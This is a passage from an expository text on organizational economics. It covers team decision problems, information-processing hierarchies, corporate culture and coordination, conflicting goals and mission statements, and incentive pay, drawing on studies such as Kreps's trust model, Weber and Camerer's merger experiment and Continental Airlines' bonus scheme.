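People at work do much the same when they take trouble to make their actions easy for others to interpret. A warehouse crew that stacks only full pallets may handle some boxes twice, but the truck driver can count the load from his cab.

The linear pair is person-by-person optimal, meaning that neither A nor B can do better by changing only their own rule. When one member's rule is linear, the other's best reply is also linear, so two members who took turns improving their rules could stay at 0.96 indefinitely. To reach 0.37, they have to change both rules together. According to Grover and Sahai (2010), in *Is Witsenhausen's counterexample a relevant toy?*, rules that round to set points can beat linear ones by an arbitrarily large factor, including when the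 random error is not normally distributed. They argue from earlier results that the core difficulty remains even if A and B have a separate channel for messages.

The exact form of the best rules was still unknown in 2020, when *Numerical Evaluation of Exact Person-by-Person Optimal Nonlinear Control Strategies* computed person-by-person optimal ones. In a preprint, *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, Lu and Li (2026) claim to have settled when linear rules are best. They say linear rules are always best if the standard deviation of the original number is at most half that of B's error, and otherwise only if the penalty for shifting is high enough. When the original number has a standard deviation of 5, the penalty would have to be nearly 100 times that in the standard version for linear rules to be best. Where they are not best, Lu and Li argue, A's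 best rule is so irregular that no formula made of finitely many algebraic operations can express it. They searched numerically at 192 combinations of the two parameters and found 39 where some other rule beat the best linear one, all in the region their theory predicts. They do not claim that simple rules perform much worse than the best one.

### How hard it is to find the best rules

Even without signalling, finding the best rules can take too long. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* recounts Tsitsiklis and Athans's proof that the general problem for teams that act only once is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

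Teams that act repeatedly face a harder problem. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) compares planning for one agent with planning for several who share a goal. The agents act in a series of steps, and the world changes partly by chance and partly through their actions. If a single agent sees the full state of the world at every step, the time a computer needs to find the best plan grows moderately with the size of the problem. If the agent sees only part of the state, the problem is PSPACE-complete, and a computer probably can't find the plan that fast. With two agents who each see a different part, the problem is NEXP-complete. Provably, no method can solve it that fast, and in the worst case the time needed most likely grows as an exponential of an exponential.

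The number of possible rules helps explain why. Suppose each of two members sees one of two signals a day and then takes one of two actions. Over ten days there are 2,046 signal histories a member could have seen, and his rule must specify an action for each. He therefore has 2²⁰⁴⁶ rules to choose from, a number with 616 digits, and an eleventh day would roughly double the number of digits. A single planner can often ignore most of his history and use only his current estimate of how likely each state is, but a member of a team must also work out what his colleague has seen and will therefore do.

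Bernstein and colleagues proved their result by turning a known hard puzzle into a task for a team. The puzzle is to cover a large square grid with tiles, given a list of which types may lie next to each other. In the team version, two squares are picked at random, and each of the two agents is told one of them and names a tile for it. The team loses a point if the squares are neighbours and the tiles clash, or if the squares are the same and the tiles differ. Forty coin flips are enough to pick two squares from a grid of about a million. The agents can be sure of losing no points only if they have agreed beforehand on a correct tiling of the whole grid, even though they will place only two tiles.

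Pooling the members' observations would turn this back into a problem for one planner. Without pooling, the difficulty can remain even when the observations together reveal the state completely and no member alone knows it. Bernstein and colleagues proved this for teams of three or more. Their results concern exact solutions in the worst case. A company can usually manage with good rules, but even a head office that wrote them all for perfectly loyal staff couldn't in general find the best ones.

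### Hierarchies that process information

Members of a team in Marschak and Radner's sense observe only part of the world but can think about it for as long as they like, whereas managers have limited time to think. Dessein and Galeotti quote Herbert Simon's remark that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention." In the 1970s the management scholar Jay Galbraith built a theory of organization design on this limit. The more uncertain the work, the more information people have to process while doing it. Rules and procedures cover routine cases, and members pass exceptions up to a boss, who becomes overloaded as exceptions multiply. The organization can then reduce the need for information by keeping spare stock and time, or by giving each unit everything it needs to work on its own. Or it can increase its capacity to process information through better information systems or direct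 contact between departments that would otherwise communicate through their superiors.

Radner (1993), in *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, modeled managers as processors that can handle only so much information at a time. He judged a network of managers by how many it needed and how long it took to turn incoming information into a decision. If 48 branches send in their sales figures and a manager needs a minute to add one number to a running total, one manager takes 48 minutes. Eight managers can each add six figures in six minutes, then combine their subtotals in pairs over three one-minute rounds, for a total of nine minutes. Sixteen managers need seven minutes. More managers would not save any time, because the subtotals still have to be combined. The manager who ends up with the grand total starts by adding raw figures like everyone else, whereas in a traditional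 pyramid he would wait for the others to finish.

Conditions change while the figures are being passed up the organization. *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale* (Van Zandt and Radner, 1999), a later paper, models how this delay affects the best size for an organization. A larger organization can spread its risks and share the cost of information, but it takes longer to process everything, so its decisions depend on older data. Orders from the top may then be consistent with one another but out of date.

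Adding up figures also loses detail. *The decentralization of information processing in the presence of interactions* (Vayanos, 2003) models an organization that builds a portfolio of risky assets through a hierarchy, where summaries lose useful information and one agent's decisions affect another's. For example, a head of trading who receives only each desk's total risk cannot see that two desks hold the same shares and would lose money on the same day.

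Besides speed, another reason to employ more managers is specialization, which Patrick Bolton and Mathias Dewatripont emphasized in *The Firm as a Communication Network* (1994). People who repeatedly handle the same kind of information get faster at it, so a group can handle a larger flow than its members could separately. But the members must spend time passing the results to one another. A hierarchy keeps this time low because each member reports to one other person.

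### Passing hard problems upward

Luis Garicano's *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000) describes a different use for a boss, which is to answer workers' questions. When people can easily tell who can solve a problem, they go straight to the specialist, as they call an electrician when the lights fail. When they can't easily tell, a hierarchy helps, with workers learning to solve the most common problems and passing the rest to a manager who has learned the rare ones. In a law firm, junior lawyers prepare the documents and partners step in where expert knowledge is needed. Training everyone to solve everything would waste most of the training, because an individual worker seldom meets a rare problem, while a manager who takes questions from many workers meets them often.

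Suppose a manager would need a quarter of his day to answer every problem one worker meets. If workers can solve 80% of their problems themselves, each takes up 5% of the manager's day, and he can serve 20 workers. If better manuals let them solve 90%, he can serve 40. Easier access to information therefore moves decisions down to workers and widens the manager's span of control, the number of people he supervises.

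Faster communication moves decisions up to managers. Suppose a telephone line cuts the time a manager takes to answer a question from a quarter of a day to a fifth. The firm can now save on training and let workers solve only 75% of their problems. Each worker still takes up 5% of the manager's day, so he still serves 20. In other cases the manager could serve more or fewer workers, because workers ask more questions but each question takes less time.

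*The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2013) illustrates the two effects with ambassadors and nurses. Ambassadors once decided matters of war and peace because they could not ask their governments in time, but now they take instructions. Nurses can now diagnose many complaints that used to need a doctor, because they can look up the information they need.

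To test the theory, Bloom and colleagues combined a 2006 telephone survey of plant managers with data on the software their firms used, covering about 950 manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries. They measured a plant manager's autonomy by how much the manager could invest without permission from headquarters, and by who decided on hiring, new products and sales. After adjusting for size, staff education, industry and country, they found that firms with enterprise resource planning (ERP), software that puts data on a company's stocks, orders and production into one system, gave plant managers 0.19 standard deviations more autonomy. Firms with an intranet, measured by the data lines connecting their sites, gave them 0.19 standard deviations less.

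On the factory floor, the relevant information technology was software for computer-assisted design and manufacturing, which few firms had. Workers mostly decided both the pace of work and who did which task in only 8% of firms overall. This was about 10 percentage points more common in firms with the software, which also had about 28% more people reporting directly to the plant manager. Workers had less autonomy in firms with intranets, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

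ERP and intranets had opposite associations with delegation, which counts against some rival explanations. Both should have led to more delegation if they mainly helped plants coordinate with one another, and to less if they mainly helped headquarters see what plants were doing. Bloom and colleagues' results also hardly changed when they controlled for the share of plant managers' pay that came as a bonus. ERP might make communication easier too, but IT managers in a separate survey of 431 German and Polish firms mostly saw it as a source of information, rating it 3.8 out of 5 for that purpose and 2.8 for passing on directives faster.

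The technology may not have caused these differences, since firms that already delegate may be keener to buy ERP. Bloom and colleagues tried to address this by using each firm's distance from Walldorf, the German town where SAP, the largest ERP vendor, has its headquarters. Firms nearer to Walldorf were more likely to have ERP, and they also gave their plant managers more autonomy. But this comparison covers only 161 firms, and the estimated effect of ERP is about ten times the original estimate, which seems too large to take literally. For intranets, they used differences between countries in the price of data lines. The estimate was again negative and much larger, but only marginally significant. They acknowledge that distance and data-line prices predict adoption less well than they would like.

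## Corporate culture as a way to coordinate

Telephones and databases help with coordination only when employees have time to use them and know what to ask. Often employees have to act on guesses about what their colleagues will do, while their colleagues are guessing what they will do. Corporate culture, meaning the habits, beliefs and vocabulary that members of an organization share and outsiders mostly don't, can make those guesses agree.

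### Two conventions, both stable

Suppose the two aircraft offices whose bolt holes failed to line up must each choose whether to draw in inches or millimetres. Millimetres would suit both better, because their suppliers use them, but using the same unit matters more. In each cell of the table, the wing office's payoff comes first.

| | Body office uses inches | Body office uses millimetres |
|---|---|---|
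| Wing office uses inches | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Wing office uses millimetres | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

Both ways of matching are stable, even the worse one, because an office that switched alone would get 0. Game theorists call such an outcome a Nash equilibrium.

If an office thinks the other will choose millimetres with probability p, it expects 3p from choosing millimetres and 2(1 − p) from choosing inches, so it should choose millimetres only if p is above 0.4. A bonus scheme that doubled every payoff would not change this threshold. The offices need a reason other than the payoffs to expect the same thing of each other.

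The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that people in this position look for something outside the payoffs that makes one option stand out. That option is a focal point, which people pick because each expects the others to pick it. Schelling described it as a matter of "what the other expects him to expect to be expected to do". In an example from *Cultural contingency and economic function*, people who have lost each other go to the place that each thinks the other will find conspicuous. The article says that game theorists made little progress in explaining focal points in the four decades after Schelling's work.

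Which option stands out depends on what people have in common. Two strangers who lose each other in a department store might both try the main entrance, while a couple who always start with coffee would both go to the café. Employees who have worked together for years are more like the couple, since their shared experience can make the same option stand out to all of them.

### Kreps on circumstances nobody foresaw

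The Stanford economist David Kreps brought this idea into the theory of the firm in *Corporate culture and economic theory* (1990). He started from the premise that employment contracts are incomplete, so employees will accept one only if they trust the employer to fill the gaps fairly.

The chapter *Transaction cost economics and the firm* in Kreps's microeconomics textbook has a small model of this trust. Player B, whom we can think of as an employee, first decides whether to trust player A, the employer. If B doesn't trust A, both get 0. If B trusts A and A behaves well, both get 1, but if A takes advantage, A gets 2 and B loses 1. When they play only once, A would take advantage, so B doesn't trust A and both get 0.

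Now suppose that each employer runs the business for one period and then retires. She can buy a firm called Honest A from her predecessor for 10, and sell it to her successor for 10 if no owner has ever abused an employee's trust. She values next period's money at 95% of today's. If she buys the firm and treats employees well, she gets 1 − 10 + 0.95 × 10 = 0.5. If she buys it and abuses their trust, she gets 2 − 10 = −8, because nobody will buy a firm with a ruined name. Staying out gives her 0. So she buys the firm and treats employees well, and they are right to trust her. The same holds at any price between about 1.05 and 20. But if everyone expects the name to be worthless, nobody pays for it and nobody trusts its owner.

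Reputation can curb an employer's temptation to exploit her power, but only if employees can tell whether she has done so. Suppose a flood closes a factory and the manager asks the office staff to shovel mud at their normal pay. No rule covers this, and reasonable people could disagree about whether the request is fair. Itoh explains in *A Retrospective* (2016) that Kreps saw culture as the answer to this difficulty. Culture in his sense is a principle, or a set of connected principles, together with the means of teaching it to people at every level. In Kreps's words, it conveys "how things are done, and how they are meant to be done". If everyone in the factory knows that all ranks do the dirty work together in an emergency, the staff can judge the manager by whether he picks up a shovel too.

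Such a principle doesn't have to give the best answer every time, but people must be able to check whether a superior followed it. The textbook chapter makes the same point about accounting firms. Each audit is different, and outsiders would struggle to judge one tailored to its circumstances. When someone challenges an audit, the question is therefore whether the accountants followed the profession's standard guidelines, even if another method would have told investors more.

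Kreps's account covers both the employer's incentives and the employees' expectations, but its formal model covers only the incentives. He wrote in 1990 that economists still needed "a framework for dealing with the unforeseen". In the model, Honest A's owners and employees know every move anyone could make, so they never face an unforeseen event like the flood. The model also explains little about ordinary staff. The textbook's example is an engineer at Honda whose slacking would barely affect the company's reputation, so his colleagues and supervisors have to keep him working.

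### Codes that only insiders understand

Other parts of culture deal with routine events. The economist Kenneth Arrow wrote in 1974 about the codes that organizations develop to coordinate their work. A code depends on the history of the group that made it, so two firms may have very different codes that work equally well. Jacques Crémer built on this idea in 1993, defining corporate culture as knowledge that much of a firm's staff shares but that isn't common in the population they come from. In his model, members must respond together to messages from outside, and the more knowledge they share, the less time they spend explaining things to one another.

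Suppose a repair crew reports 30 faults a day. If each takes four minutes to describe to a stranger but ten seconds to describe to a colleague who knows the crew's names for things, the shared names save nearly two hours a day. This is a gain in coordination, and it would be just as large if everyone in the crew were perfectly loyal. The members of an organization in Crémer's account resemble a team in Marschak and Radner's sense, except that they can also invest in making messages shorter. Kreps's principles guide people through unforeseen events such as a flood, while Crémer's codes help them communicate about faults that recur often enough to be worth naming.

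In *Cultural Conflict and Merger Failure* (2003), Roberto Weber and Colin Camerer created such codes in a laboratory to see what happens when two firms with different codes merge. They gave students at Caltech and Carnegie Mellon the same 16 photographs of offices. In each round, one member of a pair, the manager, learned which eight pictures to pick out and in what order. He described them in any words he liked, and his partner, the employee, had to select them. Both earned more the faster they finished, and they swapped roles every round.

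The pairs took 249 seconds on average in the first round, 95 in the tenth and 48 in the twentieth. Their descriptions got shorter as they sped up. One pair first gave a long account of two men and a woman looking at charts on two computers, and ended up saying "PowerPoint". Other pairs called the same picture "Guy hunching" or "Woman sitting, smiling". Another pair named a picture after a professor whose class they were both taking, because a man in it looked like him.

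After 20 rounds, Weber and Camerer merged two pairs into a firm of one manager and two employees. One employee came from the manager's original pair and the other from the acquired pair. The average time rose to 130 seconds. The newcomer took 146 seconds, and the employee who already knew the manager's code slowed to 114. In all 11 sessions, the first five rounds after the merger were slower on average than the last five before it. The average fell to 61 seconds over the final five rounds, still above the 52 seconds the pairs had averaged just before merging.

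The slowdown after the merger does not seem to come from having to direct two people instead of one. Weber and Camerer ran five sessions in which groups of three worked together from the start, and these groups were as fast as the pairs. A merged firm also needs three people instead of the four in two separate pairs, so it could take up to 69 seconds and still get as much done per worker. Merged firms got below 69 seconds in the sixth round after the merger. The loss from merging was therefore large but temporary, at least for a code with 16 words.

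The participants were too optimistic about the merger. Beforehand, they looked at both pairs' past times and predicted the merged firm's average time over the ten rounds. They knew that the person left out of the merged firm would win money for a good guess. On average they predicted 69 seconds, but the actual average was 86, and 33 of the 43 predictions were too low. Afterwards they tended to blame one another. Acquired employees had rated their old manager's ability at 6.7 out of 9 but rated the new one 4.8. Employees of the acquiring pair rated the newcomer below their familiar manager, though they acknowledged that the newcomer's task was harder.

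Everyone in the experiment gained from speed, so conflicting interests can't explain the initial slowdown, but real mergers involve those as well. Weber and Camerer cite earlier research in which businesses that had earned 11.5 cents a year per dollar of assets earned about 3 cents less after a takeover than comparable businesses. They also discuss the merger of Daimler-Benz, which had a formal style of management, with the more freewheeling Chrysler, which had been making good profits but soon began to lose money. It is difficult to say how much differences in culture contributed, and how much German dominance of the merged company, job cuts and the departure of key Chrysler staff did. *Corporate Culture as a Theory of the Firm* argues that firms exist because shared customs sometimes organize production better than detailed contracts do, and that a firm's boundary encloses the work for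 which that is true. The theory can also explain why some mergers fail.

### Clans

A shared code doesn't help a firm whose employees don't care whether the work gets done. The management scholar William Ouchi took up this incentive problem in *Markets, Bureaucracies, and Clans* (1980). He argued that the best way to control people depends on how far their goals differ and how hard it is to measure each person's contribution.

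A market works well even when people want very different things, as long as buyers can judge what they are getting. When the work is somewhat harder to judge, a bureaucracy, with its rules, supervisors and accepted authority, works better. In Ouchi's example, a steel mill employs and supervises its 10,000 workers because, as with the two men lifting a crate, nobody could say what one worker's share was worth. When even a supervisor cannot tell who contributed what, an organization can still function if its members already share its goals. Ouchi called such an organization a clan.

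Ouchi's main example was Japanese companies. They hired people without experience, trained them to adopt the company's goals, and paid them according to length of service and number of dependents, which are easy to verify. Once the training had worked, the company had little need to measure performance. Ouchi connected this with Simon's account of the employment contract, in which workers want extra pay for the risk of unpleasant orders. An employee who shared all of the employer's objectives would not ask for this extra pay.

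Clans also solve part of the coordination problem. A clan relies on traditions instead of a bureaucracy's written rules, and a member who understands the outlook behind them can work out what to do in a case that no rule covers. This is close to Kreps's principle, except that in Kreps's account employees watch their superiors because their interests still conflict. A clan lacks that safeguard. Its members judge one another by signs too subtle to serve as evidence, so a member who cheats is difficult to catch and can do great damage. Newcomers can also take years to learn the traditions. Ouchi thought that such strong shared values were relatively rare in formal organizations, and that job turnover made them rarer.

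### Identity

In 2005, the economists George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton included attachment to the organization in the employee's utility function. They assume that people place themselves in a category, such as insiders or outsiders of the firm, and feel worse when they act against its ideals. Suppose that, self-respect aside, an employee needs a bonus of more than 3 units to work hard rather than coast. If he thinks of himself as an insider, coasting also lowers his self-respect by the equivalent of 2 units, so a bonus of slightly more than 1 is enough to make him work hard. If he thinks of himself as someone who doesn't exert himself for management, working hard lowers his self-respect by the same amount, and the bonus has to exceed 5.

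This account of identity offers an answer to the incentive problem and makes precise what Simon called identification. Unlike the member of a fully socialized clan, the insider still weighs his loyalty against money and effort, and a large enough reward elsewhere would change his behaviour. But identity by itself does little for coordination. Two devoted engineers can still draw the same aircraft in different units of measurement, and if each is devoted mainly to his own office, they may take longer to agree on which units to use.

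Corporate culture also complicates the question of coherence. Someone who joins a firm as an outsider and becomes an insider within a year makes choices that fit one utility function before the change and another after it. According to Itoh, Kreps has argued that economists should accept that people's desires can change and that others can change them. Kreps regards the conditions under which a person's choices over time would seem to come from fixed preferences as even less realistic than the conditions for maximizing utility at a single moment. A firm that succeeds in shaping its staff may make them more alike at any one time but less consistent from one year to the next.

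### What companies' experience adds

John Graham, Jillian Grennan, Campbell Harvey and Shivaram Rajgopal surveyed executives in North America, and 92% said that a better corporate culture can raise a firm's value. Only 16% thought their own company's culture was where it needed to be. These are opinions, however, and executives may find it easier to blame poor results on something as vague as culture than on their own decisions.

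In a 2015 study, Luigi Guiso, Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales compared the values that companies advertise with what their employees think of them. The advertised values had no apparent relation to performance, but companies whose employees saw top managers as trustworthy and ethical did better. This fits Kreps's account, because a reputation depends on what superiors do, and any company can put "integrity" on its website. The causation could also run the other way, since managers of a profitable company can keep their promises more easily. According to the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, the sociologist Ronald Burt found that a strong culture can improve a firm's economic performance but does not guarantee it.

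Field studies of mergers have similar weaknesses. They generally find that firms with similar cultures combine more easily, but many rely on the memories of employees who stayed. Weber and Camerer point out that people who have lived through a successful merger may remember the two firms as more alike than they were. This possible bias is the main reason to take the photograph experiment seriously, even though its firms were tiny.

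### When the convention stops serving the goal

Suppose a toolmaker's sales and engineering departments share a rule that nothing ships until the engineers are satisfied. At first this is the best rule for the company. Each department gets a payoff of 4 when both follow it, 3 when both put speed first, and 0 when sales promises early delivery and the engineers take their time, or the reverse. Then customers start to care more about speed, and the payoff when both follow the rule falls to 2 for each department, while the payoff when both put speed first stays at 3.

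These are the payoffs of the offices choosing between inches and millimetres, so sales should change only if it thinks engineering is more than 40% likely to change too. It might think so in a company with a weak culture, but in a company with a strong one, the sales manager is almost certain that the engineers will carry on as before, and they are just as certain about him. The certainty about one another that made the culture useful therefore keeps both departments on the old rule.

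The toolmaker would look very coherent to an outsider, because all the choices in both departments fit a single utility function that values flawless tools for their own sake. But if the owners had set profit as the goal beforehand, the company would fall short of it every year, although neither department could do better by changing alone. The departments' choices agree perfectly, unlike those of the divisions in the company that funded the worse of two projects, yet the toolmaker still ends up with less than it could have had.

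An order from the chief executive might free the two departments, since each would then have reason to expect the other to move. But on Kreps's account the old rule was also a promise about how superiors behave, and engineers who joined because of it may see the order as a breach. In the Honest A model, an owner who breaks trust once gains 1 immediately but loses a resale worth 9.5 to her. If employees can't tell a justified exception from an abuse, she has reason to keep to the principle even when she knows it leads to the wrong decision. *Corporate Culture as a Theory of the Firm* likewise treats cultures as hard to change.

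Replacing people may not be enough either. Recruits learn the convention from colleagues, often without learning what it was for, and Weber and Camerer leave open whether a culture can survive the departure of everyone who created it. A McKinsey consultant suggested to them that merged companies have people from both sides work together on a task that is new to all of them. Neither side can then rely entirely on its old habits, so the two have to settle on a new way of working. The same approach might help the toolmaker. Weber and Camerer thought their experiment could easily test this advice, but they had not yet done so.

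## Mission statements, targets and pay

The toolmaker's owners might try to redirect both departments at once by telling everyone that profit now comes first, or by tying everyone's pay to it. Either method could get people to act on the company's goal without an order for each step. But a goal can guide people only if they know what to give up for it, and most organizations have several goals.

### Does a firm need a single objective?

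The economist Michael Jensen argued in *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function* (2002) that a manager can act purposefully only if she can tell better results from worse. He pointed out that nobody can maximize two quantities at once unless they always rise and fall together. Suppose the board asks her to increase both this year's profit and the company's market share. For a while she can do both, perhaps by fixing a fault that drives customers away. Eventually she can win more customers only by cutting prices so far that profit falls, and she has no instructions for choosing between the two. Jensen expected the result to be "confusion and a lack of purpose".

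Jensen then argued that the single objective should be the firm's long-run value. A firm adds to its value when customers pay more for its products than the inputs cost, so society usually gains too, unless the firm is a monopoly or shifts costs such as pollution onto others. Jensen also worried that managers would be less accountable under stakeholder theory, in which they should serve everyone with a stake in the firm, including employees, customers and suppliers. Without a rule for how much of one group's benefit to trade for another's, managers can defend almost any decision, even one that mainly benefits themselves. Under Jensen's proposal, "enlightened value maximization", managers still pay attention to these groups but use long-run value to decide how much to spend on each.

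The first part of Jensen's argument supports having a single objective, but doesn't show which one. It rules out only a list of goals without weights. A company that counted each extra dollar of wages as worth 50 cents of profit would care about both wages and profit, and its choices could still fit one utility function. The case for firm value rests on Jensen's claims about society and accountability. The accountability claim is stronger, because outsiders can observe a share price, whereas managers who chose their own weights could quietly change them.

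Edward Freeman, Andrew Wicks and Bidhan Parmar defended stakeholder theory against two advocates of shareholder value in *Stakeholder Theory and "The Corporate Objective Revisited"* (2004). They pointed out that shareholders are stakeholders too, and that a firm makes money for them by offering its customers, staff and suppliers something worth having. They wanted managers to say what value the firm creates and what relationships they want with these groups. This is a fair description of much of a manager's work, but it gives no rule for when the groups' claims conflict.

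Others have defended conflicting goals directly. In 1975 the management scholar Steven Kerr described the folly of rewarding one thing while hoping for another, as when a university hopes for good teaching but promotes people for research. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, replied that organizations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that rewarding one while hoping for the other can be wise. The university, for example, may need to promote people for research and give speeches about teaching so that neither goal disappears.

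### When managers cannot weigh their goals

If managers could put a weight on every goal, pursuing several would be no harder than pursuing one. *Hoping for A to Z While Rewarding Only A* (Ethiraj and Levinthal, 2009) examines what happens when they can't. People find it hard even to weigh categories of their own spending against each other, and companies commonly have 50 to 60 top-level measures. In one of the paper's examples, a salesperson has a customer whose needs the current product mostly meets, but a product due in six months would suit the customer better. Selling now may leave the customer dissatisfied, but waiting may lose the customer to a competitor.

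Ethiraj and Levinthal simulated a company with 24 yes-or-no decisions divided among four departments. Each choice contributes a random amount between 0 and 1 to each of the company's goals, and a goal's score is the average of the 24 amounts. In each of 250 periods, a department tries reversing one decision and keeps the change only if no goal suffers. With one goal, the score rises from 0.5 to about 0.66. With two, the average score reaches about 0.58, and with eight it stays at 0.5.

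These numbers follow from simple probability. With one goal, each decision ends up at the better of two random amounts, which averages 2/3. With two goals, one option is better on both for only half of the decisions, and the company leaves the other half alone, so the average is halfway between 1/2 and 2/3. With eight goals, one option is better on all eight for only one decision in 128. A manager who could add up the eight scores would pick the option with the higher total and reach about 0.56.

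The company freezes even though everyone in it has the same eight goals and sees the same numbers. In a second version, Ethiraj and Levinthal added 120 links through which decisions affect one another's results. The company does slightly better with up to four goals but freezes again with eight.

In tests, three ways of giving managers only part of the list of goals all beat asking everyone to pursue everything. The whole company can pursue one goal and ignore the rest, each department can have its own goals, or the company can take the goals in turn. The Japanese equipment maker Komatsu took its goals in turn, concentrating on quality in the early 1960s, on costs from 1965 to 1970, and then on expansion abroad.

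With four goals, the three methods did about equally well. With eight, giving departments separate goals did best, because somebody was still working on each one. Separate goals work less well when departments depend heavily on each other. Taking turns lost ground at every switch, just as a company's costs may rise again when it turns its attention to quality. But when goals tend to conflict, taking turns does better than sticking to one goal, because the goals neglected by sticking to one suffer.

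With these methods, a company gives up coherence so that it can act at all. A company that takes turns follows one utility function in the 1960s and another in the 1970s, and one that divides its goals among departments may again fund the worse of two projects. Both have bounded consistency. The simulation supports Jensen's claim that unweighted goals cause trouble, but counts against the idea that only a single overall objective can get managers to act together. It also assumes that managers can't weigh goals at all. By the same arithmetic, if decisions aren't linked, a company that pursued one of its eight goals would average 0.52, compared with 0.56 for a manager who adds up all eight, so even rough weights could be worth having.

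According to Texas McCombs' *When Firms Pursue Multiple Goals, Organization Design Is Crucial*, firms whose people often coordinate face to face or receive performance pay have less trouble pursuing several goals than firms that coordinate through information technology.

### Do mission statements help?

A mission statement is a formal document that sets out an organization's lasting purpose. It is the easiest way to tell everyone the goal, but it seldom gives the relative importance of its aims. For example, an airline that promises to be both friendly and punctual hasn't told its gate agents whether to hold the door for a late passenger.

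*Looking for the value of mission statements* (Desmidt, Prinzie and Decramer, 2011) combined two decades of studies comparing mission statements with financial performance and found a small positive relation. Its size depended heavily on what the studies measured, ranging from 0.08 in one group to 0.41 in another. If these figures are correlations, as is usual in such work, mission statements would account for less than 1% of the differences in performance in the first group and about 17% in the second. According to Rice Business, the business school of Rice University, another review, by Vikas Mittal and Shrihari Sridhar, found that the correlation was statistically zero. One study in that review covered 136 large Canadian companies and found no significant relation between having a mission statement and return on assets. The results for charities may be better. *Mission statements and performance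 in non-profit organisations* reports a significant positive relation, whose strength depended on employees' emotional commitment.

Having a mission statement is weak evidence that a company's employees believe it. *Corporate Purpose and Financial Performance* (Gartenberg, Prat and Serafeim, 2019) therefore measured purpose with a survey of about 500,000 employees at about 500 US companies, using their agreement with statements such as "My work has special meaning: this is not just a job". Purpose by itself was unrelated to financial performance. But high-purpose companies came in two kinds. In some, employees also described a friendly workplace, agreeing, for example, that they had fun at work. In others, they said that management had a clear view of where the organization was going and made its expectations clear.

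Companies with both purpose and clarity had better accounting results and stock returns in later years. Rockwood, writing for the consultancy Insigniam, puts the difference in stock returns at up to 7.6% a year. Gartenberg and colleagues controlled for current performance, so the result doesn't simply reflect employees' pleasure at working for a successful firm. But employees might have seen success coming, and managers who explain their plans well may also be better at other things.

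The relation came from the answers of middle managers and professional staff, not those of senior executives or hourly workers. IESE Insight, a business-school publication, offers an explanation based on contracts. Stock options reward the people at the top, and hourly contracts spell out the simpler tasks at the bottom. People in the middle have to turn the strategy into work without large rewards or detailed contracts to guide them. Their contracts leave the most unspecified, so a clear purpose is most useful to them. Clarity may also help with coordination, since a manager who knows what her superiors expect of her can guess what they expect of her peers.

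### Paying everyone for the common result

Suppose ten partners share their team's earnings equally. Each chooses an effort a, which adds a to the earnings and costs him a²/2. The team does best if everyone chooses a = 1, where the last bit of effort costs as much as it earns. Each partner then keeps 0.5 after the cost of his effort. But a partner receives only a tenth of what he adds, so he stops at a = 0.1, and everyone keeps only 0.095.

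Bengt Holmström proved in 1982 that no way of dividing the earnings solves this free-rider problem if the partners always divide exactly what they earn. To have the right incentive, each partner would have to receive all of any extra money he brought in, which is impossible if they share it. A target can solve the problem. Suppose each of ten partners gets 1 if earnings reach 10 and nothing otherwise. A partner who slacks then loses his whole share, so he prefers to work as long as the others do. After a bad year, though, the partners would rather share what they have than throw it away. Everyone knows this in advance, so the target doesn't deter slacking. Holmström concluded that the team needs an outsider who pays the partners when they reach the target and keeps the money when they don't. In Alchian and Demsetz's account, the person who keeps the remainder also watches the workers, but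 Holmström's outsider doesn't have to.

The target can also fail because of what the partners expect of each other. A partner who expects the other nine to do nothing would have to reach the target of 10 alone, at a cost of 50, so he does nothing either. A group bonus can therefore turn an incentive problem into a coordination problem, like the choice between inches and millimetres.

Continental Airlines was close to its third bankruptcy in 1994. Its chief executive, Gordon Bethune, wanted better punctuality from employees whom INSEAD's case study *Continental Airlines* (2009) describes as cynical and demotivated. From February 1995, the airline promised all 35,000 hourly employees a $65 bonus for each month it ranked among the top five large US airlines for on-time arrivals (Knez and Simester, 2001, *Firm-Wide Incentives and Mutual Monitoring at Continental Airlines*). A ranking allows for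 bad weather across the country, which hurts competitors too.

Knez and Simester concluded that Continental's bonus scheme raised employees' performance, even though each worker had a strong incentive to free ride. If a baggage handler's extra effort raised the chance of a bonus by one in ten thousand, it was worth less than a cent a month to him. Knez and Simester compared the change in performance at airports where workers could earn the bonus with the change at airports where they couldn't because Continental had contracted out the ground work. This comparison screens out improvements that affected the whole airline, such as better schedules.

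Knez and Simester attribute the success of Continental Airlines' firm-wide bonus for on-time performance to mutual monitoring. Employees worked in autonomous groups, whose members could see who was slacking. This explanation is incomplete, because correcting a colleague also takes effort, and the benefit, like that of working harder, is spread over 35,000 people. It helps that people loading the same aircraft notice slacking without trying and have to do the slacker's share themselves, which gives them their own reason to object.

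The bonus may also have worked by changing expectations. Everyone could check the ranking each month, and every payment showed that management kept its promises. The INSEAD case uses the bonus to teach relational contracts, which are promises that people keep because they value the future relationship, as in Kreps's model of trust. But Bethune's managers also changed other things. AirlineGeeks' *The Continental Turnaround* describes bulletin boards with company news and a hotline for employees' suggestions, with a response promised within 48 hours. Contractors' staff probably got neither these changes nor the bonus, so the comparison between airports can't fully separate their effects.

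### Paying for what the firm can measure

If a firm can measure each person's output, it can avoid free riding by paying for that output directly. But output depends partly on luck. *Incentives between firms and within* sets out the standard model, in which a fixed wage protects the worker completely from bad luck but gives him no reason to work harder. Selling him the business for a fixed fee would give him the full reward for extra effort but leave him with all the risk. Firms therefore compromise by combining a fixed wage with pay that depends on output.

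Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that paying for results can be harmful when a job includes several tasks and the firm can measure only some of them. Suppose a mechanic repairs machines and teaches apprentices, and his employer can measure only the repairs. Each repair takes an hour. A day's work is worth 100 × √(repairs) + 100 × √(hours of teaching) dollars to the firm. The mechanic doesn't mind working eight hours a day, however they are divided between the two tasks, but working h hours beyond that is as unpleasant to him as losing 2.5h² dollars.

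| Pay | Repairs | Hours of teaching | Value of the day, less the cost of extra hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary only | 4 | 4 | $400 |
| Salary plus $1 per repair | 8.2 | 0 | $286 |
| Salary plus $10 per repair | 10 | 0 | $306 |
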